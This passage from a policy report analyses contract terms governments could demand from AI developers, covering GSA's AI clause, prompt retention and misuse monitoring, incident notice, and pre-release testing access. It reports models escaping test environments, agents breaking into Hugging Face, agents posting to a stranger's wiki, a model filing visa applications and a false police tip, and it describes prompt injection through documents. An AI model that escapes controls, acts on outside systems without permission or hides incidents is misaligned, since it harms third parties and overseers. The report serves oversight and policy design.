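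The sharpest remaining dispute was over flow-down, the duty to pass terms on to suppliers. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft covered the whole supply chain, including developers that might have no contract with the government. GSA received more than 75 comments, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes complaints from both ends of that chain. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model might never see any government data and could not fulfil the duties, so the rule would exclude the model from federal work.

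GSA settled most of these limits in the final text of its AI contract clause. The table draws on Pullin and colleagues for the drafts, and on Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* for the final text.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Any AI a contractor provides or uses in the work | Language models that process government data, except those built into common products such as word processors | AI that the government buys, including document and productivity tools |
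| Suppliers covered | Every AI supplier, through the main contractor | Four types of supplier, each with its own duties | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | "Maximize" American-controlled models | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractors must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
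| Notice of weakened safeguards | Seven days | Seven days, or as soon as practicable for unplanned changes | Seven days |
| Suspension by the government | Until the problem is fixed | Until the problem is fixed | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Capped by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The exception for open models covers only fully open ones, whose code, training data and weights are all public. It excludes models with only public weights, including many of the downloadable models that a government might use as a fallback. A coalition could not copy the American preference for domestic suppliers, because almost every frontier developer is foreign to it.

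### Provisions worth copying, and some to avoid

The March draft exempted technical data such as token counts (a measure of how much text a model processes) from its rules unless the data revealed "government usage context", but it never defined that phrase. At a listening session in July, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, proposed a test. Will (2026) recounts in *‘Hallelujah’* that she asked whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether somebody could infer this from many records even if no single one shows it. GSA's final text includes a definition very close to hers.

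Under that definition, a monthly token total on an invoice probably reveals nothing, while hourly totals for each team in the trade ministry might. A coalition could adopt the definition almost unchanged, but it should add that the developer may use the records for billing, security and running the service, since billing requires some record of usage. The March draft's ban on letting government data inform "operations" was too broad. Read literally, it might have stopped a developer from adding servers for a ministry whose use was growing.

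Limiting flow-down to companies that handle government data is sensible for privacy but suits safety terms poorly. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews put the principle as "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Under this rule, if a cloud company runs the model and the developer never receives a prompt, the developer may fall outside the clause, even though only the developer knows whether it has weakened the model's safeguards. The cloud company can pass on only what it is told. This is another reason for a coalition to have the developer sign directly.

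The seven-day notice covers material changes that weaken a model's guardrails, make its answers less truthful or increase bias. The requirement remained after both rounds of comments, probably because companies only have to report changes, not delay them. But officials may use the changed model for a week before they hear about the change. A coalition could ask for advance notice for high-risk uses and accept notice within seven days afterward for other uses.

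Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the Wiley alert. The drafts had a 72-hour deadline for security incidents, but a company can violate the clause without being attacked, for example if an engineer copies the wrong folder into a training set. The buyer would be very unlikely to discover that mistake, so the reporting requirement usefully supports the training ban.

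GSA also kept its right to run automated tests on models in service. The tests can cover safety, bias, truthfulness and anything else the government decides, including "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know what that phrase meant. A coalition could avoid this dispute by listing the safety and security properties it wants to test. It should also keep the March draft's classification of the government's test questions as government data, because the training ban then stops developers from training on the questions to improve their scores.

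GSA's drafting history is encouraging for limits on data handling. Companies objected most to terms that would change how a model behaves, exclude foreign components, or make them responsible for firms they do not control. GSA dropped or narrowed most of those terms but kept the training ban unchanged from the first draft to the second. However, GSA buys for the developers' own government, and developers will probably be less patient with a coalition of foreign governments. The final text is also only weeks old, and Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still sees "several areas that could hamper technology companies" that want to sell to the government.

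Will also reports that companies threatened to sell to agencies outside GSA unless the terms changed. A coalition would have the same problem if its members could still buy separately, since a developer could refuse the pooled contract and offer its own standard terms to each ministry. Members could prevent this by agreeing to include the same minimum data rules in every AI contract they sign, pooled or not.

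### Deleting prompts and catching misuse

The strictest privacy rule is zero retention, under which the developer processes a prompt and stores nothing. This conflicts with safety, because developers keep prompts mainly to find people who misuse their models. An automatic filter can check each request as it arrives, but some misuse is visible only across many requests. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had split their work into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. A developer that stored nothing would have been much less likely to connect them.

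Government accounts need monitoring too. A criminal can steal an official's password, and an employee can abuse legitimate access. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that an AI agent will read, to make the agent follow them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an intruder sends four harmless-looking requests a day and that the pattern becomes recognisable after 30 of them. A developer that keeps prompts for seven days never holds more than 28 of the requests, so it never sees the pattern. If it kept them for 30 days, it could spot the intruder on the eighth day. Real detection is less tidy, but short retention does help an attacker who spreads requests out over time.

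Longer retention is a particular problem for the agencies with the most sensitive work. When an analyst at a cyber-defence agency asks a model to take apart a piece of malware, the request looks much like one from a criminal who wants to write malware. Safety filters will often flag such prompts, and developers keep flagged prompts longest and are most likely to show them to a human reviewer. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, the company could have kept the agency's most sensitive prompts for two years, while routine ones were deleted within a month. A clause that sets a 30-day limit therefore has to specify whether the limit covers flagged material. It also needs a line, like the one in GSA's final text, that gives the clause priority over the company's terms of service.

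A court can override a developer's promise to delete data. In May 2025 an American judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat records it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero retention, for whom it had no records to preserve. So zero retention gives protection against such orders that a short deletion period doesn't, and some ministries will want it for that reason alone.

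For routine office work, the coalition can accept a compromise close to the usual commercial practice. The developer would scan prompts automatically and delete them after 30 days. Its staff could read a prompt only after an alert, and the government could see a log of every reading. The March draft's "eyes off" rule was similar, since it let people review data when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. Contractors may still object. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the US government, told GSA that its members cannot stop a commercial AI provider from having people review content. The developer should therefore sign this term itself, since it can control who reviews the content.

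For more sensitive work, the government could instead store the full prompts on its own systems, while the developer keeps only an account code and a risk score for each request. If the scores for one account looked suspicious, the developer would ask the government's security team to examine the text and reply within, say, 24 hours. If no reply came, the developer could suspend the account. The developer would keep most of its ability to see patterns over time, provided the scores are good. The stored records would also help investigators after a break-in. GSA's drafts required companies to preserve relevant logs for 90 days after an incident, but a company with zero retention might have few logs to preserve.

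This arrangement fails if the government itself misuses the model. A developer that forbids mass surveillance, for example, would be relying on the ministry to report its own violation. Some developers may therefore refuse the arrangement for police and intelligence agencies, or ask for a short list of forbidden uses that both sides can enforce. The coalition could offer to have an independent inspector inside the government, such as a data protection authority, answer the developer's questions. That would be slower, and secret services would dislike it, but the developer would not have to rely on answers from the agency it suspects.

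Very secret work may justify zero retention with no outside monitoring. The agency would then have to do the monitoring itself, so the coalition should reserve this option for agencies with the staff to do it.

### What a buyer can check

The account's control panel should show an administrator the retention period, the region where the service runs and whether the customer has agreed to share data. Government engineers can also confirm that their own network sends traffic only to the agreed addresses, but they can't see where the company copies the data afterwards.

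Access logs provide a little more oversight. If a log shows that a company employee opened a prompt, an official can ask why. But the company produces the log, and it may not record an engineer who reaches the data by another route.

Reports by independent auditors cover part of what the buyer cannot see. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, for instance whether it removed departing employees' access on time. Large developers already commission these reports for business customers, so providing a copy would cost them almost nothing. A buyer should check which systems the auditor examined, because a clean report on the customer service platform is not evidence that the training cluster is secure. Governments could share the cost of more specific inspections, which would fall under audit rights.

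A buyer cannot confirm from outside that its documents were left out of a training set. Officials could plant invented facts in their prompts, such as a village that does not exist, and ask later models about it. A correct description of the village would be strong evidence of a breach. A wrong answer would show very little, because models do not memorise most text that appears only once in their training data. The government also could not verify a certificate of deletion, because it has no complete list of the copies.

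A buyer that does not want to rely on the developer's word that it will follow these limits can keep the data out of the developer's hands. A cloud provider, or the government itself, would run the model on machines the developer cannot access. The developer would have to agree to put its weights there, and the host would have to take over the monitoring. If the host is a cloud provider, the government has to trust that provider instead. For most office work, a coalition will probably find it more practical to require a senior officer of the developer to sign a statement each year that the company has not trained on the coalition's data. A false statement would be grounds for ending the contract and recovering money.

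## Notice of safety and security incidents

Notice of incidents should be the second-easiest term to obtain. Developers already owe similar reports to regulators in Brussels and California, and writing a report does not delay any sales. If a team to handle the coalition's notices cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be about 3% of the lower profit estimate for a $1 billion contract. Banks also ask their suppliers for notice of breaches, so the term gives a developer little reason to prefer private customers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts the principle. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notification of "the right sets of actors."

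The hard part is drafting the clause, which has to define what counts as an incident, when the notice period starts, how long it lasts and who receives the report.

### What counts as an incident

A government customer would want to hear about four kinds of event:

- **Breach of the buyer's data:** prompts, files or usage records reach somebody who should not have them.
- **Theft of model weights:** somebody copies the weights of a frontier model, or may have done so.
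- **Dangerous behaviour by a model:** a model evades the controls on it or acts on outside systems without permission, whether a customer is using it or the developer is testing it.
- **Serious misuse by another customer:** somebody uses the developer's model to attack a member's computer systems, for example.

A clause that covers only incidents "in connection with the service" would certainly cover a breach of the buyer's data. But a developer could reasonably argue that it excludes the theft of weights from a research cluster no customer uses, or misbehavior by a model months before it goes on sale. The clause should therefore state that it covers the whole company, including unreleased models. The developer would have to report more incidents, but could still release and sell its models as before.

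The clause also has to cover the developer's contractors. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems during tests that a security firm, Irregular, had accidentally connected to the internet. Irregular would not say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A developer can report only what its contractors tell it, so the clause should require it to put the same reporting duty in their contracts.

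Government testers can cause incidents too. Martin also recounts that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model sent phishing emails to real software developers and planted malicious code in a real project during an AISI test. A coalition whose institutes test models should promise to give notice of incidents as well as receive it.

Definitions of an incident that depend on harm leave large gaps. California's law covers theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it quietly for a year without triggering a report. Broad words such as "critical" can take years to define. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, the United States still has no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

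A coalition can partly avoid both problems by listing events instead of degrees of harm. It could also make the company's own response a trigger for notice. After its models broke into another company in July, OpenAI quarantined one model's weights and delayed some training runs. A developer that takes such steps evidently thinks the event is serious and would struggle to argue otherwise to a customer. Minor events, such as a model trying and failing to reach a blocked website, could go into a monthly summary so that officials aren't flooded with alerts.

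### When the clock starts

A three-day deadline means little if the developer decides when it starts. California counts from the discovery of an incident, while New York's law counts from when the developer determines that one occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the version signed in December 2025. A cautious lawyer could spend weeks on that determination before the deadline starts to run.

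The clause also has to specify whose knowledge counts, because one team in a large company may know something that another does not. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an unusually detailed example. In late May, one internal team saw an AI agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. From 10 July, agents used exposed passwords and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

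A three-day notice period would have started on 20 July if it ran from when OpenAI's leaders understood what had happened, but in late May if it ran from when any employee responsible for safety or security had reasonable grounds for suspicion. With the earlier start, OpenAI would have had to send a notice more than five weeks before the break-in. That notice would have described an agent that got onto the internet. It might not have alarmed anyone, but it would have given government testers a reason to ask how OpenAI was isolating its models.

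A coalition should start the notice period when any safety or security employee reasonably suspects an incident. Developers may object that this makes them responsible for what every engineer notices. To address this, the clause could excuse a late report if the company had a working system for passing warnings upward and an employee failed to use it.

### Deadlines and recipients in existing rules

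The main existing duties come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, two American state laws and the standard cyber clause in US defence contracts. The code is voluntary, but the developers a coalition would mainly buy from have signed it. The code supplements the EU's AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay".

| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
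|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious harm involving the model, or a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, up to 15 for other harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Exempt from public records requests |
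| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | May depend on rules the office writes |
| US defence contracts, clause 252.204-7012 | A cyber incident affecting defence information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours from discovery | Defense Department | The department protects company information but can share it for purposes such as law enforcement |

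BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the two shortest European deadlines. After the initial report, the developer must send the AI Office an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). California's deadlines come from the text of the law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The United States has been rewriting its procurement rules, so a drafter who borrows from the defence clause should check the current wording.

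A sensible standard deadline for notice to the coalition is 72 hours. New York, the Defense Department and the GSA clause all use it, so a developer could run one process for all of them. An ongoing attack on a member's systems or a danger to life justifies a 24-hour deadline. A deadline much shorter than that would take engineers away from stopping the attack.

The developer should send the report directly, not through a reseller, to one duty desk, which would alert the other members. The desk could be at a member's cybersecurity agency. A safety institute that keeps office hours would be a poor choice, because a 24-hour warning could arrive when it is closed.

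### The governments that receive nothing

None of these rules requires a developer to notify the governments of the UK, Canada, Japan, Australia or South Korea. California may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the US federal government, but its law does not mention foreign governments. EU member states are better placed, although a report to the AI Office does not automatically reach a national ministry that uses the model. Data protection laws in many countries require notice, but only of personal data leaks.

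Sending the coalition a copy of a report that the developer has already written would take almost no extra work. Canada would then learn of a serious incident from the developer within days instead of reading about it in the newspaper. The California provision restricts public access to the reports the state holds, but it doesn't stop a developer from giving its own report to a customer. The least demanding version of the clause would therefore require the developer to send the coalition any safety or security incident report it makes to any government, on the same day, minus anything the law forbids it to share.

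That version would be worth having even if developers refused everything else, but it gives buyers no notice of an incident when no law requires a report.

### A suspected theft of model weights

Suppose that on day 0 an analyst notices that a server holding a frontier model's weights has sent an unusual amount of data to an unknown address. She thinks theft is plausible. On day 10, outside investigators confirm that somebody copied the weights. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.

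| Rule | Who learns of the theft | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | AI Office | Day 5, or day 15 if the developer waits for confirmation |
| California | Nobody, unless it leads to death or injury | Never |
| New York, once in force | Probably nobody, for the same reason | Never |
| US defence clause | Defense Department, if the affected system holds defence information | Day 3 |
| A clause that only copies existing reports | All coalition members | Day 5 or day 15 |
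| The proposed clause, with its own list of events | All coalition members | Day 3 |

The defence clause would often not apply, because a developer has little reason to keep military documents on the machines that store its weights. The copying clause depends entirely on the EU code, and therefore on the developer's interpretation of when the European deadline starts. The proposed clause could give British and Japanese cyber agencies up to 12 more days to prepare for an attacker with a copy of the model that has no safeguards and no company monitoring its use. They could speed up urgent software repairs and look for signs that someone was selling the weights.

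Suppose the thief uses the model in an attack on a hospital, a patient dies, and the developer discovers the connection on day 40. California's deadline for an ordinary report would be day 55. The 24-hour rule would apply only if people were still in imminent danger.

### How long the State Department waited

A 2026 incident at Anthropic shows how much of the delay between an incident and its disclosure a notice clause could remove. One of the company's test models submitted a US visa application through the State Department's public website in May and another 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department on 8 October. Anthropic published an account the next day. The department said that it had not processed any of the applications and that the model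 had not hacked its systems. An Anthropic model also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder.

The State Department therefore heard more than four months after the first application and at least eight days after the discovery. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have heard by 3 October at the latest, but Anthropic would not have noticed any sooner. To speed up discovery, the coalition would need to require the developer to search its old logs regularly for unauthorised actions, perhaps every quarter, and report what it finds.

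If the model had filled in Canadian visa forms instead, the rules in the table would probably not have required a report to anyone. Fake applications that nobody processes cause little harm, but a government would still want to know that a company's model was submitting them.

The White House responded that notice was "not optional", although Curi and colleagues found no stated penalty for a company that fails to give it. The demand is based on an accord that six AI companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. A White House task force is now building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss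 new laws or rules at its first official meeting. A coalition could ask to receive the same warnings once the system exists.

### Objections

Early reports are often wrong, as developers will point out. In its first public statement on the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) blamed a "pre-release model" among others. A week later, the company said it had never intended to release this model, and that its models had also used exposed passwords for accounts on four other services. In August, an investigation by the research institute METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

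But the July statement was still useful because it correctly told other companies that a model could escape from a test environment and break into real systems. In the first notice, the coalition should ask only for what the developer has seen, which models and customers the incident may affect, what the developer has done so far and how sure it is. Corrections should carry no penalty if the developer made the original statement in good faith. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission already says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a contract could use the same wording.

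Leaks are a more serious concern, because a report may describe a security hole that the developer has not yet closed. If each of ten governments had a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. The duty desk should therefore send every member a short alert but limit the technical details to a few named specialists until the developer has fixed the problem. Members should also check their freedom-of-information laws, because a contract cannot override them. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so a confidential notice could be inside information, and officials who read it should not buy or sell the stock.

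There is good evidence that companies will define incidents narrowly. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that it filed no formal report on two other episodes. In one, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online store of free software. Outside researchers said the agents had looked for a security flaw to exploit, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. In the other, agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board, leaving roughly 17,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says the wiki episode doesn't fit neatly into the code's categories of security breaches and serious harm.

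OpenAI may have had a defensible reading of the rules in both cases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test at all. A contract can specify in one sentence which incidents the developer must report. Under the list proposed above, both episodes would count as incidents because a model acted on somebody else's system without permission.

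The hardest objection to answer with drafting is that a developer's home government can forbid disclosure. The US government is currently pushing for disclosure, and its task force told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public. It might prefer secrecy if a foreign intelligence service stole an American model and US agencies wanted to monitor the thief. No contract can oblige a developer to break the law, but the clause can require it to challenge overly broad orders where it legally can, and to send the notice as soon as the ban ends.

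The coalition could also ask a senior officer to sign a statement every quarter that the company has reported all incidents. If the officer declined to sign, that would suggest an unreported incident without disclosing any secret. However, a government determined to keep the incident quiet might forbid that signal as well. The UK, Canada and Australia might still learn of the incident through their intelligence partnership with the United States, which does not include Japan, South Korea or the EU.

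### Finding out about incidents that nobody reported

If a developer does not disclose an incident, the buyer will learn that the notice clause was breached only later, if at all. Outsiders discovered several of the incidents in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective exposed the wiki incident, and that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed it. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

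Regulators can demand documents that a customer never sees. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August 2026, sent questions to the two companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. California must publish an anonymous annual summary of incident reports starting 1 January 2027. If the first summary counted six incidents and the coalition had heard of only two, the coalition would know to ask each supplier about the other four, though some of those might involve companies that do not supply it.

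Whistleblowers can also reveal incidents, but the law only partly protects them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's protections concern catastrophic risks, with a threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and exclude the outside firms that test models. That law might therefore not protect an employee who learned of a hidden data breach. The contract could fill some of this gap by barring the developer from punishing staff or contractors who report a violation of the clause to the duty desk.

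The penalty for hiding an incident has to reflect the chance of getting caught. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales and legal fees, and that a hidden incident has a one in four chance of being discovered. Hiding it is then cheaper unless the penalty exceeds $200 million. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Braidwood, the head of a compliance company. At the same odds, the larger fine adds an expected cost of only $750,000.

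A penalty of a quarter of the annual price of a $1 billion contract would be $250 million, which is enough in this example. That is also more than the lower estimate of the developer's profit, so the developer will accept it only for deliberate concealment confirmed by an independent arbitrator. The penalty for ordinary lateness should be much smaller, perhaps a fixed sum per day, or a company that has missed the deadline will have a reason never to report the incident. The clause should not penalize the incident itself, since that would discourage honest reporting.

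Theft of weights is harder to deter this way because a careful thief leaves traces mainly on the developer's servers, whereas agents that post on a stranger's wiki leave traces on the stranger's server. If the chance of discovery fell to one in twenty, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion, the contract's full value for a year. No developer would sign that, so for thefts the coalition would need someone who can read the developer's internal incident log.

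## Access for government testers before a model is released

Government testers who can use a model before its release may find problems while the developer can still fix them, whereas incident notices reach buyers only after something has gone wrong. Developers already give the American and British governments this kind of access, so a coalition has a fair chance of getting it if it doesn't also ask for the power to delay releases. The US government is a greater obstacle than the developers, because in September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models away from British testers.

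### What testers need

Testers need access to the model, documents about it, enough time, and an agreement on who may see their results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, according to how much of the model's inner workings testers can see.

With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with the reasoning it writes out first. This lets them find obvious faults, but if the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or its safeguards stopped it. They can find out if the developer gives them a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, but that version would also be very useful to a criminal who stole a tester's password.

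Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and often permission to train the model further. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question correctly 30% of the time. Testers who can only ask the question would need about 100 attempts to estimate that rate to within 9 percentage points. If the answer is a single word, testers who can see the probabilities can read the rate almost directly.

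White-box access lets testers see all the model's internal calculations. They can then look for abilities or behaviour that never appear in its answers, but a dishonest tester could also learn enough to copy parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving this access through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or letting testers work at the developer's offices.

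| What testers get | What they can learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary version | How the product will behave for most customers | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Roughly how capable the model is at dangerous tasks | How well the finished product's safeguards work |
| Grey-box access | More exact measures of ability, and how further training changes the model | Much about why the model behaves as it does |
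| White-box access | Signs of hidden abilities or behaviour | Whether they have found every fault |
| Documents only | What the developer tested and which safeguards it added | Whether the documents are accurate |

Documents make the other kinds of access more useful. For example, testers who know which topics the developer removed from the training data know where to look for gaps. Documents are much less useful alone. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre at the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, aimed to judge how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's published report on the two models was, not to evaluate the models themselves.

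A coalition could also ask a developer to answer yes or no when asked whether the government testers' findings contradict its internal results. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once confirmed to the research institute METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an answer reveals no trade secrets, and a false one would embarrass the company if it came out.

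Testers' biggest constraint is often time. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests but usually too short to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

Extra testing time matters most for finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 tasks, and testers can run 500 tasks a week (both figures are invented). They would have a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in one week of testing, and an 86% chance in four weeks.

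The agreement on results should let the developer correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker, but not change the conclusions. It should also let testers warn their own government's cyber agency about an urgent danger without asking the developer first.

### Testing by the US government

CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations.

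An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created another route, which focuses on cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this framework to create a compulsory licence.

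The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. A coalition that asked for 90 days would be seeking a term that the developers' own government had already dropped.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. A coalition that wants to copy the American period should state which release it means. Otherwise a developer could give a model to hundreds of selected companies and still claim not to have released it.

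Outsiders know little about how the framework has worked since August. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but officials then declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

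The framework has evidently not stopped developers from releasing powerful models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after the White House announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Nobody outside the process can tell how long the government had the model or what government testers found.

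Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). A coalition therefore can't assume that American test results will be available to it.

### Testing by the UK and other governments

AISI has tested leading developers' models before release since soon after the UK founded it in 2023, also on a voluntary basis. Its work with OpenAI goes beyond a single test before each launch. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in-depth access for AISI, roughly weekly meetings between the teams and quick fixes for weaknesses the testers found. A coalition should try to copy this arrangement, because testers who already know a developer's systems spend less of a short test period setting up.

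No other likely member has a comparable public record of testing models before release. The EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to investigate a model, but that power is better suited to checking a suspected problem than to examining every model before launch. The Network's other members have mostly tested models that were already available. Pre-deployment access would therefore be new for most of the coalition, while the UK would gain a right to access that developers now grant voluntarily.

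### The hold on British testing

Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but that Fable has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is open only to vetted users. On 10 September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, which worried British government officials. AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but Fable's safeguards would hide many of the abilities that AISI wanted to measure.

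Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it the next day. A senior American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first because "they're American companies".

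It is unclear whether this request explains Anthropic's earlier decision to limit Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations. The company said at the time that it was working with the government to widen access. The American official also said that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model, which suggests a connection. Anthropic declined to comment.

The US government changed its mind within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The White House and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that testing would continue. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had lobbied for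 the reversal and was "very confident" that the UK could test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

Britain got its access back through diplomacy. It had a well-funded institute, a minister who pressed the case and a close intelligence relationship with the United States. Spain or South Korea might have waited longer. A coalition could improve their chances if all its members lobbied together for access, though the US government might find a bloc of foreign testers more worrying than one ally.

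### What a contract can promise against a home government

If the US government issues another export order like the one in June, foreign testers will lose access whatever the contract requires.

The September intervention was different because, as far as public reporting shows, it was a request. AISI had no contractual right to the models, so a company that agreed broke no promise. If the company had owed access under a contract, it could have asked the White House for a written order, and officials would have had to decide whether the issue justified one. Officials would probably drop some requests rather than put them in writing.

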